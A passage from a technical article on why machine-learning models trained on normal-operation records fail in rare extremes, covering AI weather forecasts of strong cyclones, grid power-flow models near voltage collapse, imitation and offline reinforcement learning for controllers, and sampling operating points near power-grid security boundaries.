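One test case was 2023's Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The models trained on the full record or on the control dataset forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. Nearly all of their forecasts went below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones first predicted that Lee would weaken, and their predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five-day forecast. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast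 was wrong.

The result was the same for the other 19 cyclones. When a forecast started after a cyclone's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the models trained without such storms predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. Yet they predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones as well as the models trained on the full record did.

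The models generalised from one ocean to another. Those trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify, and many forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full record. The North Atlantic models also did much better than those trained without any strong cyclones.

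All five training sets contained storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two. By analogy, records of line overloads from a neighbouring town may help the labelling model recognise overloads, but they are less likely to help it recognise growing oscillations.

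The experiment covered one model and one type of weather because training is expensive. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, since they learn in much the same way, but leave open whether models extrapolate more easily to other extremes, such as heat waves.

### Successful forecasts of unprecedented weather

Newer models have since forecast some unprecedented events well. In April 2024, the area around Dubai averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted over 50 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute this success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, many of them at least as wet. They briefly retrained GraphCast after capping the rainfall of those storms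 at 30 mm and leaving Dubai's own records unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

This is good evidence that the model used information from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model could not extrapolate, because the cap removed the heavy rainfall but also gave the model false examples in which strong storms brought only 30 mm. The 2025 cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it left out the strong storms.

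Two large comparisons of record-breaking weather seem to contradict each other. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI models tested had a lower average temperature error than a leading physics-based model, but all the tested models did worse than it on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts showing the range of possible weather), compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2.

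Much of the disagreement comes from the type of forecast. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single value and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, such a model should predict 39 °C. It will then fail to forecast that a 40 °C record will be broken, even if it has correctly learned that the chance is one half. Wessel and colleagues tested models that produce many possible forecasts, which avoids this problem. An engineer can likewise have the labelling model give the probability that a point is insecure instead of only the more likely label.

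The success with heat records doesn't overturn the cyclone experiment, because both heat comparisons defined a record by the previous maximum at one place in one calendar month. The training data could therefore include equally hot weather elsewhere or in another month. The success also doesn't extend to every hazard. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, a leading AI model, located cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. Training on suitable data appears to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on general weather data, and its intensity forecasts beat those of specialised regional models.

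### Power grids near voltage collapse

Voltage in a power grid is hard to extrapolate because it changes slowly at first and then very quickly. As demand rises, the voltage at the receiving end of a line falls until the line reaches a maximum load, beyond which the power flow equations have no solution. For a simple line without losses, supplying a load that draws no reactive power, the voltage as a fraction of the source voltage is

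*V* = √[(1 + √(1 − *x*²)) / 2],

where *x* is the load as a fraction of the maximum. At half the maximum load, the voltage has fallen by only 3%. At the maximum it has fallen by 29%.

An engineer who has data only up to *x* = 0.5 could fit the simpler curve *V* = 1 − 0.136*x*², accurate to within 0.1% over that range. At the maximum load, the curve predicts a voltage of 86%, but the true voltage is 71%. This error is about 200 times the largest error within the range of the data, and it makes the grid look safer than it is.

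Large AI models of the grid make the same kind of error. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow (2026)* tested the GENCO model on a standard 118-node test grid, raising the load towards its maximum, about 2.5 to 3.4 times the base load. Within its training range, GENCO tracked the voltage at the weakest node. Beyond that range, its predicted voltage fell much more slowly than the true voltage, and at the maximum load its error was roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger.

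Training on states near the limit helps. *PFΔ (2025)*, a benchmark for models that calculate power flows, found that models trained without such states had only limited performance on them. The reverse gap was smaller for two models with built-in physical equations, which still did well on ordinary states after training only on states near or approaching the limit. A model that learned purely from examples did much worse.

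Adding more ordinary data is a less reliable remedy. *ML-OPF-Bench (2026)* tested models that choose generator settings to meet demand at low cost within the grid's limits, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 35,000 examples. The predicted settings got closer to the best ones, but some violations of the grid's limits fell more slowly than the prediction error, and others did not fall consistently. Adding severe cases had a clearer effect on forecasts of storm-related power cuts. In *Addressing the data imbalance issue in machine learning modeling (2026)*, training on synthetic storms that had passed checks for physical consistency reduced one measure of forecast error by 39%.

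Known physics can sometimes replace the missing examples. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) describes a neural network trained only on a grid with all its lines working. The network can still be used to estimate the state of the grid after the loss of any single line, because engineers already know how removing a line changes the grid's equations. The method applies the network repeatedly, correcting the estimate each time until it stops changing. On the 118-node test grid, this took only a few rounds and gave accurate results.

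## Why controllers trained on normal operation do not learn to recover

A controller's mistakes change the grid, unlike those of a model that only labels operating points. If a controller starts the town's generator ten minutes late, it must then deal with an inflow that the dispatcher would have prevented, and the dispatcher's log contains no example of how to handle it.

The simplest way to build a controller from a log is *imitation learning*, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The trained model is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. Suppose a policy sets the generator's output every five minutes and matches the dispatcher's action in 99.9% of held-out records.

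### How small errors compound

That 99.9% applies only to states the dispatcher brought about. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a policy's actions influence which states it reaches next, and showed how much this can worsen its performance.

Let *ε* be the probability that the policy errs in a state from the expert's record, let *T* be the number of steps, and let each error cost 1. In the worst case, the first error leads to an unfamiliar state from which the policy never returns, so every later step is an error too. The first error comes at step *t* with a probability of at most *ε*, and it then costs *T* − *t* + 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

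*ε* [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *ε* *T*(*T* + 1) / 2 ≤ *T*²*ε*.

A day has 288 five-minute steps. With *ε* = 0.001, a policy that recovered immediately from every error would average about 0.3 errors a day. A policy that never recovered would average 38 errors in the first day and 138 over the first two days, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the errors.

In many systems, errors do less harm. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra cost is at most *uTε* if the expert could recover from any single error at a cost of at most *u*. But for this bound, *ε* must be the error rate in the states the policy itself leads to, which can't be measured from a log of the dispatcher's work.

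These bounds treat an action as either right or wrong. That suits a switch, but a generator's output is nearly always slightly wrong. For such continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with *T*, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. Their result covers every smooth, deterministic policy trained only on an expert's records, whatever the training method. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose actions would destabilise the other, and records that don't show which system the policy is controlling.

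An error that is tiny in the log can become large in use, as the unstable voltage from the feedback example shows. Apart from disturbances, the voltage follows *y*(*t*+1) = 1.4 *y*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), and the expert steadies it by setting *u* = −*y*. If the voltage in the log hardly ever leaves its target, a policy that sets *u* = −0.3*y* will match the expert's actions almost exactly, because its actions and the expert's are both close to zero. Once this policy controls the voltage, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, so after ten steps the deviation is 2.6 times as large.

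Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain imitation works if the expert's records are spread widely enough over the possible states, but a well-run grid's records don't meet this condition. More complex policies can help too. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, policies that carried out several predicted actions before checking the state again accumulated less error, but every learned policy eventually did worse than doing nothing.

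### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which asks the expert about the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. The expert runs the system, and engineers train a first policy on the record.
2. The policy runs the system while the engineers record every state it reaches. The expert may take some of the decisions in early rounds, when the policy is still poor.
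3. The expert states the right action for each recorded state.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

One test used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain imitation, extra laps by a human expert did not improve the policy, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds of training the kart never fell off.

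In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitating policy often got stuck against them because the expert's demonstrations never included that situation. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the right actions for those situations, and the policies learned to get free.

Nobody can run step 2 on a live grid, because it gives control of the network to a policy that the engineers expect to fail. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but engineers can't undo a city's blackout that way. Letting the policy propose actions while the dispatcher keeps control is safer, but the grid then visits only the dispatcher's states, so the new data have the same gap as the old.

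A policy may also be unable to copy the expert perfectly. For example, a dispatcher may learn by telephone that a crew is working near a line, while the policy has only the meter readings. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a policy must make some mistakes, and that only interaction with the environment can show which ones have serious consequences.

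A simulator makes step 2 harmless, but step 3 still needs an expert to supply the answers. In the Mario test, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. In a simulated grid, it could be a program that calculates good generator settings.

### Copying a reaction instead of its cause

Another problem arises when the log contains traces of the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked.

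Grid logs are full of records of the dispatcher's previous actions, which a controller can learn to copy. Suppose the dispatcher switches the town's generator on once a day and off once a day, and the log has a reading every four seconds. A policy that always repeats the last recorded action is right for all but 2 of the day's 21,600 readings, an accuracy of 99.99%. But if that policy takes control while the generator is off, it will never switch the generator on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*.

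Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with this history was better at predicting demonstrations held back from training, but it drove only 54% as far as the policy without it and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The difference in distance is stronger evidence than the difference in collisions, because collision counts varied a lot between runs.

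Their remedy treats every subset of the inputs as a possible set of causes, trains one network that can work with any of them, and then looks for the right subset by either asking the expert about selected states or running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards. It can need far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, but it still requires expert answers or trial runs in addition to the log.

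The problem persists. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another. The general remedy, asking the expert as in DAgger, takes a lot of the expert's time.

### Synthetic mistakes in ChauffeurNet

Engineers can also add mistakes to the record themselves, as Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did in *ChauffeurNet* at the self-driving company Waymo. Their training data contained about 60 days of continuous expert driving and no collisions. A policy that only imitated these drives would get stuck behind a car parked in a narrow street, or hit it.

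To create a mistake, the researchers moved the car at the midpoint of a recorded stretch of driving by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position that rejoined the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers kept these on purpose. Added penalties for overlapping with another object and for leaving the road taught the policy to avoid both. Altered examples counted one-tenth as much as real ones, so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

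Five policies were tested in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. In one situation, the car approached a curve off-centre and at an angle. In another, it had to pass a parked car.

| Training | Recovered on the curve | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 0 of 20 | about half the time |
| with altered paths | about 10 of 20 | about half the time |
| with altered paths and penalties | about 10 of 20 | about half the time |
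| the same, with imitation counting half as much | 20 of 20 | about half the time |
| the same, but ignoring imitation in a random half of examples | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Training on the altered paths clearly taught the policy to recover on the curve, but alone it did not help it with the parked car. For that, the policy also needed the penalties and training that sometimes put avoiding a collision ahead of copying the expert. The last policy wasn't the best on every test, since it grazed the edge of the road in two tests with a slow car ahead, but it was good enough to drive a real car.

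The researchers also tested two of the policies on 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving. The policy trained only by imitation drove much worse but had the smaller prediction error, so an engineer who chose between them on that measure would have picked the one that could not recover.

An engineer can draw a car's path back to the middle of a lane using only geometry, but constructing a comparable example for a grid requires the power flow equations, because returning the grid to a secure state depends on how voltages and flows respond to each action. The mistakes synthesized to train ChauffeurNet were also small departures from good driving. Bansal and colleagues expected that a policy would need to explore in simulation for situations such as merging, where other drivers react.

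Another option is to record an expert's real corrections by adding small random disturbances to each action as the expert works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that this limits compounding error in continuous control. On a live grid, though, the corrections would all start close to normal operation, which is also the drawback of small test signals.

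### Learning from rewards in a fixed log

*Reinforcement learning* searches for actions that earn high rewards, usually by trying them, instead of copying an expert. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes its aim as finding a policy that earns more reward than whoever produced the log.

Many methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on. They repeatedly adjust it towards

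*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *γ* is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over all possible next actions *a*′. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), which concerns industrial plants, identifies the source of the trouble: this calculation needs values for actions that nobody took.

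Taking the maximum favours actions whose value the model has overestimated. If ten untried actions are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. A learner that could experiment would try that action and find that it was worth nothing, but an offline learner passes the error on to earlier states. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) warns that the estimates can diverge.

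Suppose the reward in the town is minus the cost of power, with a large penalty for an overload. The dispatcher prevents every overload, so the penalty never appears in the log. The log does record that running the generator costs money and that leaving it off on quiet evenings was cheap. A learner that extrapolates from this will also leave the generator off when demand is 150 MW.

The usual defence is to be pessimistic about actions that are missing from the data. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, lowers the values of missing actions and raises those of recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating missing actions at all. Either method would keep the town's policy close to what the dispatcher did at 150 MW, which was to run the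 generator.

Pessimism helps as long as the log contains at least one good action for the current state. If the generator fails, the inflow jumps to 150 MW, a state that does not appear in the log. Every response, whether disconnecting some customers, calling for reserves or waiting, is then equally untried, so marking them all down gives the policy no reason to prefer one to another.

*Safe* offline reinforcement learning adds an explicit limit on expected harm, or "cost". But *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines the problem using a log that contains both safe and unsafe sequences. These methods thus start with unsafe examples, which the records of a well-run grid lack.

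Even with such examples, many policies exceed the cost limit. *CORMA* (2026) compares methods on ten simulated control tasks with a limit of 1. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are offline methods that penalise cost, yet BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on nine tasks and BEAR-Lag on all ten. BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe sequences, exceeded it on nine, with costs of up to 1.98. As expected from the theory of compounding error, copying only safe behaviour did not produce a safe policy.

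BC-Safe looked more cautious in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), where it had both lower cost and lower reward than BCQ-Lag on all five tasks compared. On one button-pressing task, its reward was 0.06, against 0.24 for BCQ-Lag, so BC-Safe may have been safer partly because it did little.

### What a safe record reveals about hidden limits

A log of safe states alone is not enough to locate the security boundary. But if the operator was trying to save money, the log may contain a clue, because cheap actions the operator never took may have been unsafe.

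Suppose imported power costs €60 per megawatt-hour and power from the town's generator costs €110. At a demand of 150 MW, the dispatcher always generates 55 MW locally, although importing all the power would save €2,750 an hour. Either the dispatcher is wasting money or some rule forbids an inflow much above 95 MW.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for robots. For each safe demonstration, the algorithm samples other paths to the same goal that score better on the task's objective and obey all the known rules, such as motor limits. If the demonstration was the best safe path, each better-scoring path must break an unknown rule. The algorithm then looks for a set of forbidden states that includes at least one state from every better-scoring path and none from the demonstrated paths.

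In a small example, a robot crossed a grid of 25 squares, any of which might be forbidden. That allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares. Four safe demonstrations reduced these to 256. Adding the more efficient paths left 3, and no further demonstration could have distinguished between them.

Safe demonstrations can reveal only the edge of a forbidden region. A more efficient path that goes deep into the region also crosses its edge, so nobody can tell which states on the path are unsafe. Chou and colleagues proved that any state one can identify as unsafe with certainty lies within one time step's movement of the edge.

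The inference also depends on knowing the operator's costs. If the town's generator also heats nearby homes, running it may be worthwhile even when the lines have room to spare, in which case the supposed limit doesn't exist. If the limit is real, it is the dispatcher's limit of about 95 MW, which is set below the security boundary to leave a margin.

The 2018 algorithm required knowledge of how the system responds to each action. Zhang, Chou and Chiu removed this requirement in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). They trained one model on safe demonstrations to predict the system's response, made small random changes to the expert's actions, and kept the changes that the model predicted would earn a higher reward. They used these as synthetic unsafe examples to train a second model, which learned the limit.

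The new method was compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings that might include violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the true and predicted unsafe regions, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they covered, averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, policies that used the learned limits broke the true limits 35–97% less often. The largest improvement was on a four-legged robot, where violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps and reward fell by about 10%.

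These results show that a record of only safe operation can contain useful information about danger. However, they depend on a known reward and on a response model that has to extrapolate from safe states to unsafe ones. That extrapolation is likely to be poor on a grid close to voltage collapse. Even if the limit is known, a controller still has to learn how to bring the grid back once the grid has crossed it.

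### Learned grid controllers in 2026

Recent grid controllers are trained on simulated failures. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) uses conservative Q-learning to train a policy for the relays that trip faulty lines. Its fixed dataset consists of simulated faults instead of records from a live grid. This gives the policy examples of faults to learn from, but their quality depends on the simulator.

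*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) also uses simulation after training. A learned policy proposes an action, and a separate program called a *shield* simulates the result and blocks the action if it is unsafe. Malik found that reinforcement learning without this layered design was brittle under stress, and that methods designed only for safety were too conservative.

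The shield applies the same check however poorly the policy was trained, which makes it valuable in unfamiliar states. But it can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If a line and the generator were both lost, the shield might correctly block every action proposed by a policy that had never been trained on such an emergency, and the remaining line would still be overloaded.

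## Simulating operating states near the limit of safety

A simulator can supply the insecure operating points that the log of a well-run grid lacks, but choosing its settings at random produces too few secure points, because nearly all possible settings are insecure. The labelling model needs many points of both kinds, especially near the security boundary.

### How small the secure region is

Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications*, estimated an upper bound on the size of the secure region in 15 test cases, on grids of 3 to 500 nodes. They ruled out settings that they could prove would make the grid break one of its limits. In the median case, this left about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the space of settings. Someone choosing settings uniformly at random would need about 14 million attempts on average to land in that remainder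 once, and the point could still be insecure. For a 300-node grid with 125 adjustable settings, the remainder was about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of the space.

The region is so small because many settings have to be right at once. The median case was a 39-node grid with 19 settings. If each setting were acceptable over 42% of its range, regardless of the others, all 19 would be acceptable in only 0.42¹⁹, or 7 × 10⁻⁸, of the space. Real settings depend on one another, so this is only a rough estimate, but it explains why the region is so much smaller for larger grids.

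### Three ways to choose operating points

*Historical sampling* fits a statistical model to past operation and draws new points from it. Gillioz, Dubuis and Jacquod (2024), in *A large synthetic dataset for machine learning applications in power transmission grids*, generated 20 years of hourly data this way for a 4,097-node model of the continental European grid. They had public records only of each country's total demand, so they divided it among the nodes by local population and added random variation that kept the daily, weekly and seasonal cycles. Such points resemble ordinary operation and tend to reproduce the gaps in the log, although Gillioz and colleagues say their method can be adjusted to produce points closer to the grid's limits.

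*Uniform sampling* covers the whole range of settings, including those that rarely occur. A common version, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each setting's range into equal slices and takes one sample from each slice, which prevents clumps. But few samples land near the boundary. When Giraud and colleagues drew 4,000 samples this way for each of two test grids, only 110 and 138 fell within a quarter of a percentage point of their damping limit.

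*Boundary-seeking sampling* runs most of the simulations near the boundary where the label changes. One version, importance sampling, draws extra points around early samples that fell near the boundary, so it works poorly if hardly any did. Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, instead use what they call a *directed walk*, which starts from points spread across the whole space and moves each one towards the boundary.

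### Ruling out regions without simulating them

Before any walk begins, it helps to discard the regions that cannot contain a secure point. The set of feasible operating points has a complicated shape because the power flow equations are nonlinear. A *convex relaxation* replaces this set with a larger one that contains it and has no dents or holes, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. Any point outside the larger set is infeasible, but a point inside it may be feasible or infeasible.

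Take a point *x̂* outside the larger set, and let *x*\* be the nearest point that belongs to the set, at a distance *R*. Thams and colleagues discard everything within *R* of *x̂*, since nothing there can be feasible. Venzke and colleagues showed that one can discard much more, namely every point *x* for which

(*x*\* − *x̂*) · (*x* − *x*\*) < 0.

These are all the points on *x̂*'s side of the flat surface that passes through *x*\* at right angles to the line from *x̂* to *x*\*. If one of them were feasible, the straight line from *x*\* to that point would lie inside the convex set, and a short move along it would lead closer to *x̂* than *x*\* is. This is impossible because *x*\* is the nearest feasible point to *x̂*.

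In the example of the town with two lines, the flat cut discards more than the first method does. At a demand of 180 MW and local generation of 20 MW, the inflow is 160 MW, and the nearest secure point is 150 MW of demand with 50 MW of generation. The distance *R* between the two points is about 42 MW, so the first method discards a circle with that radius. The flat cut discards every point with an inflow above 100 MW, which is everything on that side of the security boundary. In a test on two larger grids, 50 flat cuts left about 10⁻⁵ of the space, while 50 spheres left about a tenth of it.

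### Walking towards the boundary

Thams and colleagues required a grid to survive any single line outage on their list with a damping ratio ζ of at least 3%, at which each swing of an oscillation is about 17% smaller than the one before. They counted a point as near the boundary if its ζ was between 2.75% and 3.25%. The procedure has six steps:

1. Spread starting points evenly over the space with Latin hypercube sampling.
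2. Discard infeasible regions, first for the intact grid and then for the five most critical outages, and draw new starting points from what remains.
3. At each starting point, simulate the single most critical outage and calculate ζ for the least damped oscillation.
4. Change each generator's output slightly to see how ζ responds, then move in the direction that brings ζ towards 3% fastest. Take smaller steps as ζ gets closer.
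5. Once ζ is between 2.75% and 3.25%, simulate all the neighbouring points as well, and continue by changing one generator at a time by the smallest step. Stop on reaching a point that is already in the database, or after a maximum number of steps.
6. Check every point with a ζ of at least 2.75% against all the other outages.

Step 4 is the method of steepest descent. If *d*(*x*) = |ζ(*x*) − 3%| is the distance from the boundary and *αₖ* is the step size, the next point is

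*xₖ*₊₁ = *xₖ* − *αₖ* ∇*d*(*xₖ*).

Because *d* ignores the sign of the difference, secure and insecure starting points both move towards the boundary.

A walk needs far fewer simulations if its steps shrink as it nears the limit. Suppose the town draws 150 MW with no local generation, so the inflow is 50 MW over its limit. A walk could raise generation by 20 MW at a time while the inflow is more than 25 MW from its limit, by 5 MW when it is closer, and by 1 MW once it is within 5 MW. It would try 0, 20, 40 and 45 MW, then every megawatt up to 51, and find the boundary at 50 MW after ten simulations. Trying every whole-megawatt output from 0 to 120 MW would take 121 simulations.

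Step 6 is necessary because the walk considers only one outage at a time. To choose that outage, Thams and colleagues rank lines by how much of the grid's total flow they carry, which is quick but approximate. On a 14-node grid, this method picked the most critical outage 95% of the time. Without step 6, some of the remaining points might have been labeled "secure" even though another outage would have made them insecure.

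### How many boundary points the walks found

| Test grid | Method | Time | Points found near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | directed walks | 3.77 minutes | 1,457 |
| 14 nodes | importance sampling | 37 minutes | 1,457 |
| 14 nodes | simulating every point | 556 minutes | 1,457 |
| 162 nodes | directed walks | 37.07 hours | 183,295 |
| 162 nodes | importance sampling | 35.70 hours | 901 |

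The 14-node grid was small enough for Thams and colleagues to verify the result. With outputs in steps of 1 MW and one fixed pattern of demand, it has about 2.5 million operating points, and only 0.06% of them are near the boundary. When each walk could take up to 25 steps, the walks found all the points near the boundary in a tenth of the time that importance sampling took. They found 95% of them when the maximum was 10 steps.

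The 162-node grid has more than 10²⁹ points, too many for the same check. The walks found about 200 times as many points near the boundary as importance sampling did in a similar time, but an unknown number remain unfound. The length of the walks mattered even more here. They found 3,118 points in about nine hours with a maximum of 5 steps, and 183,295 with a maximum of 40. In the 40-step run, the final check of all outages took two-thirds of the computing time.

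Thams and colleagues then extended the search to double outages. They started from stable points near the single-outage boundary, applied the two worst outages together and repeated the walk, finding 52,107 points near the new boundary in 8.5 hours. They first had to widen the permitted voltage range, because in some cases they could find no secure point. Their final check covered only pairs that included a point's most critical single outage, so it could have missed a worse pair.

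To see whether the extra points were useful, they trained one decision tree on all the points simulated by the walks and another on all those from importance sampling. On the same 90,000 new points, the first tree was 85.91% accurate and the second 73.00%. They also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN count correct answers for the two labels, and FP and FN count the two kinds of mistake. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The first tree scored 0.62 and the second −0.09, so the second tree's labels were worthless despite its accuracy of 73%.

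This can happen when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 800 of 1,000 points have one label and 200 have the other. A tree that gets 725 of the 800 right, but only 5 of the 200, is 73% accurate and has a coefficient of −0.10.

Half of the 90,000 test points came from directed walks and half from importance sampling, so each tree's training data resembled one half of the test set. Thams and colleagues reported only combined scores, so it is unclear whether the first tree also did better on the half that resembled the other tree's training data.

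### Whether boundary points make a better model

In a fuller comparison, Giraud and colleagues combined the flat cuts with directed walks and generated 10,000 points this way, 10,000 by uniform sampling and 10,000 by importance sampling. They trained a decision tree on each dataset and tested every tree on points from all three methods. They also tested the trees on points from the walks that were very close to the limit, with ζ between 2.9% and 3.1%.

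They scored the trees by

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of secure points labelled "secure", FP the number of insecure points labelled "secure", and FN the number of false alarms. A perfect model scores 1. Unlike the F₂ score, F₁ gives both mistakes the same weight, although an insecure point labelled "secure" is far more dangerous. On the 162-node grid, the scores were:

| Tree trained on | Uniform test points | Importance-sampling test points | Directed-walk test points | Points very close to the limit |
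|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform samples | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| importance samples | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| directed walks | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The uniformly trained tree would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on more uniform samples, because most of those points are far from the boundary and easy to label. Close to the boundary, it scored 0.42. That is lower than the 0.67 a program would score by calling every point "secure" in a test where half the points are secure.

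The walk-trained tree scored 0.72 partly because the points very close to the limit came from the same method as its training data. Its score of 0.99 on uniform points is more convincing. About 79% of its training points were near the boundary, yet it labelled points from all over the space as well as the tree trained on uniform points. On importance-sampled points, though, it scored 0.82, clearly below the 0.97 of the tree trained on such points. Its advantage near the limit was also smaller on the 39-node grid, where it scored 0.77 and the uniformly trained tree scored 0.67.

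Most of the remaining mistakes were close to the boundary. When a misclassified point had a damping ratio (ζ) above 3%, the cause was often a violated voltage or line-flow limit, and rarely poor damping alone. The walks follow only the damping ratio, so they don't target points near the other limits. Studying voltage collapse would require a walk that follows the distance to collapse, which takes much longer to calculate than the damping ratio.

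The mix of labels had almost as large an effect as the location of the points. In a separate test on the 162-node grid, the walks produced unequal numbers of secure and insecure points. Giraud and colleagues trained one tree on 10,000 of these points, drawn at random, and another on equal numbers of each label. Balancing the labels raised the score on points very close to the limit from 0.59 to 0.85, and the score on uniform points from 0.90 to 0.97.

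A balanced dataset, with equal numbers of secure and insecure points, overrepresents insecure points, so a model trained on it will overstate the danger in ordinary operation. Suppose the model gives odds of 99 to 1 that a point is insecure, but only 1 point in 10,000 is insecure in reality. Dividing the odds by 9,999 corrects for this and gives a probability of about 1%. The correction assumes that the simulated secure and insecure points resemble those that occur on the real grid, which is usually untrue of points chosen for being near the boundary.

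### Keeping ordinary operation in the data

A model for a control room will spend nearly all its time on ordinary states, so it has to be right about those too. Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac (2023), in *Generating quality datasets for real-time security assessment*, combined the three kinds of sampling. They took 14,250 measurements from the French grid in 2012, made at five-minute intervals, and scaled them to fit a 118-node test grid. They then built their dataset in three stages:

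1. Fit a *copula* to the measurements and draw new points from it. A copula is a statistical model that describes how variables move together separately from how each one varies.
2. Add unusual but feasible points by repeatedly aiming for the middle of the widest gap between existing values. Stop when the dataset's Wasserstein distance from the points of the first stage reaches a chosen limit.
3. Sort the points into clusters, find the one with the most even mix of secure and insecure points, and generate more points there.

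To label a point, they simulated a short circuit and called the point secure if all the generators' rotors stayed within 180 degrees of each other for ten seconds. For a short circuit at one node, trees trained on different datasets had these average F₁ scores:

| Training data | Historical test points | Uniform test points | Rare test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| historical record | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
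| copula only | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| uniform samples | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| first two stages combined | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

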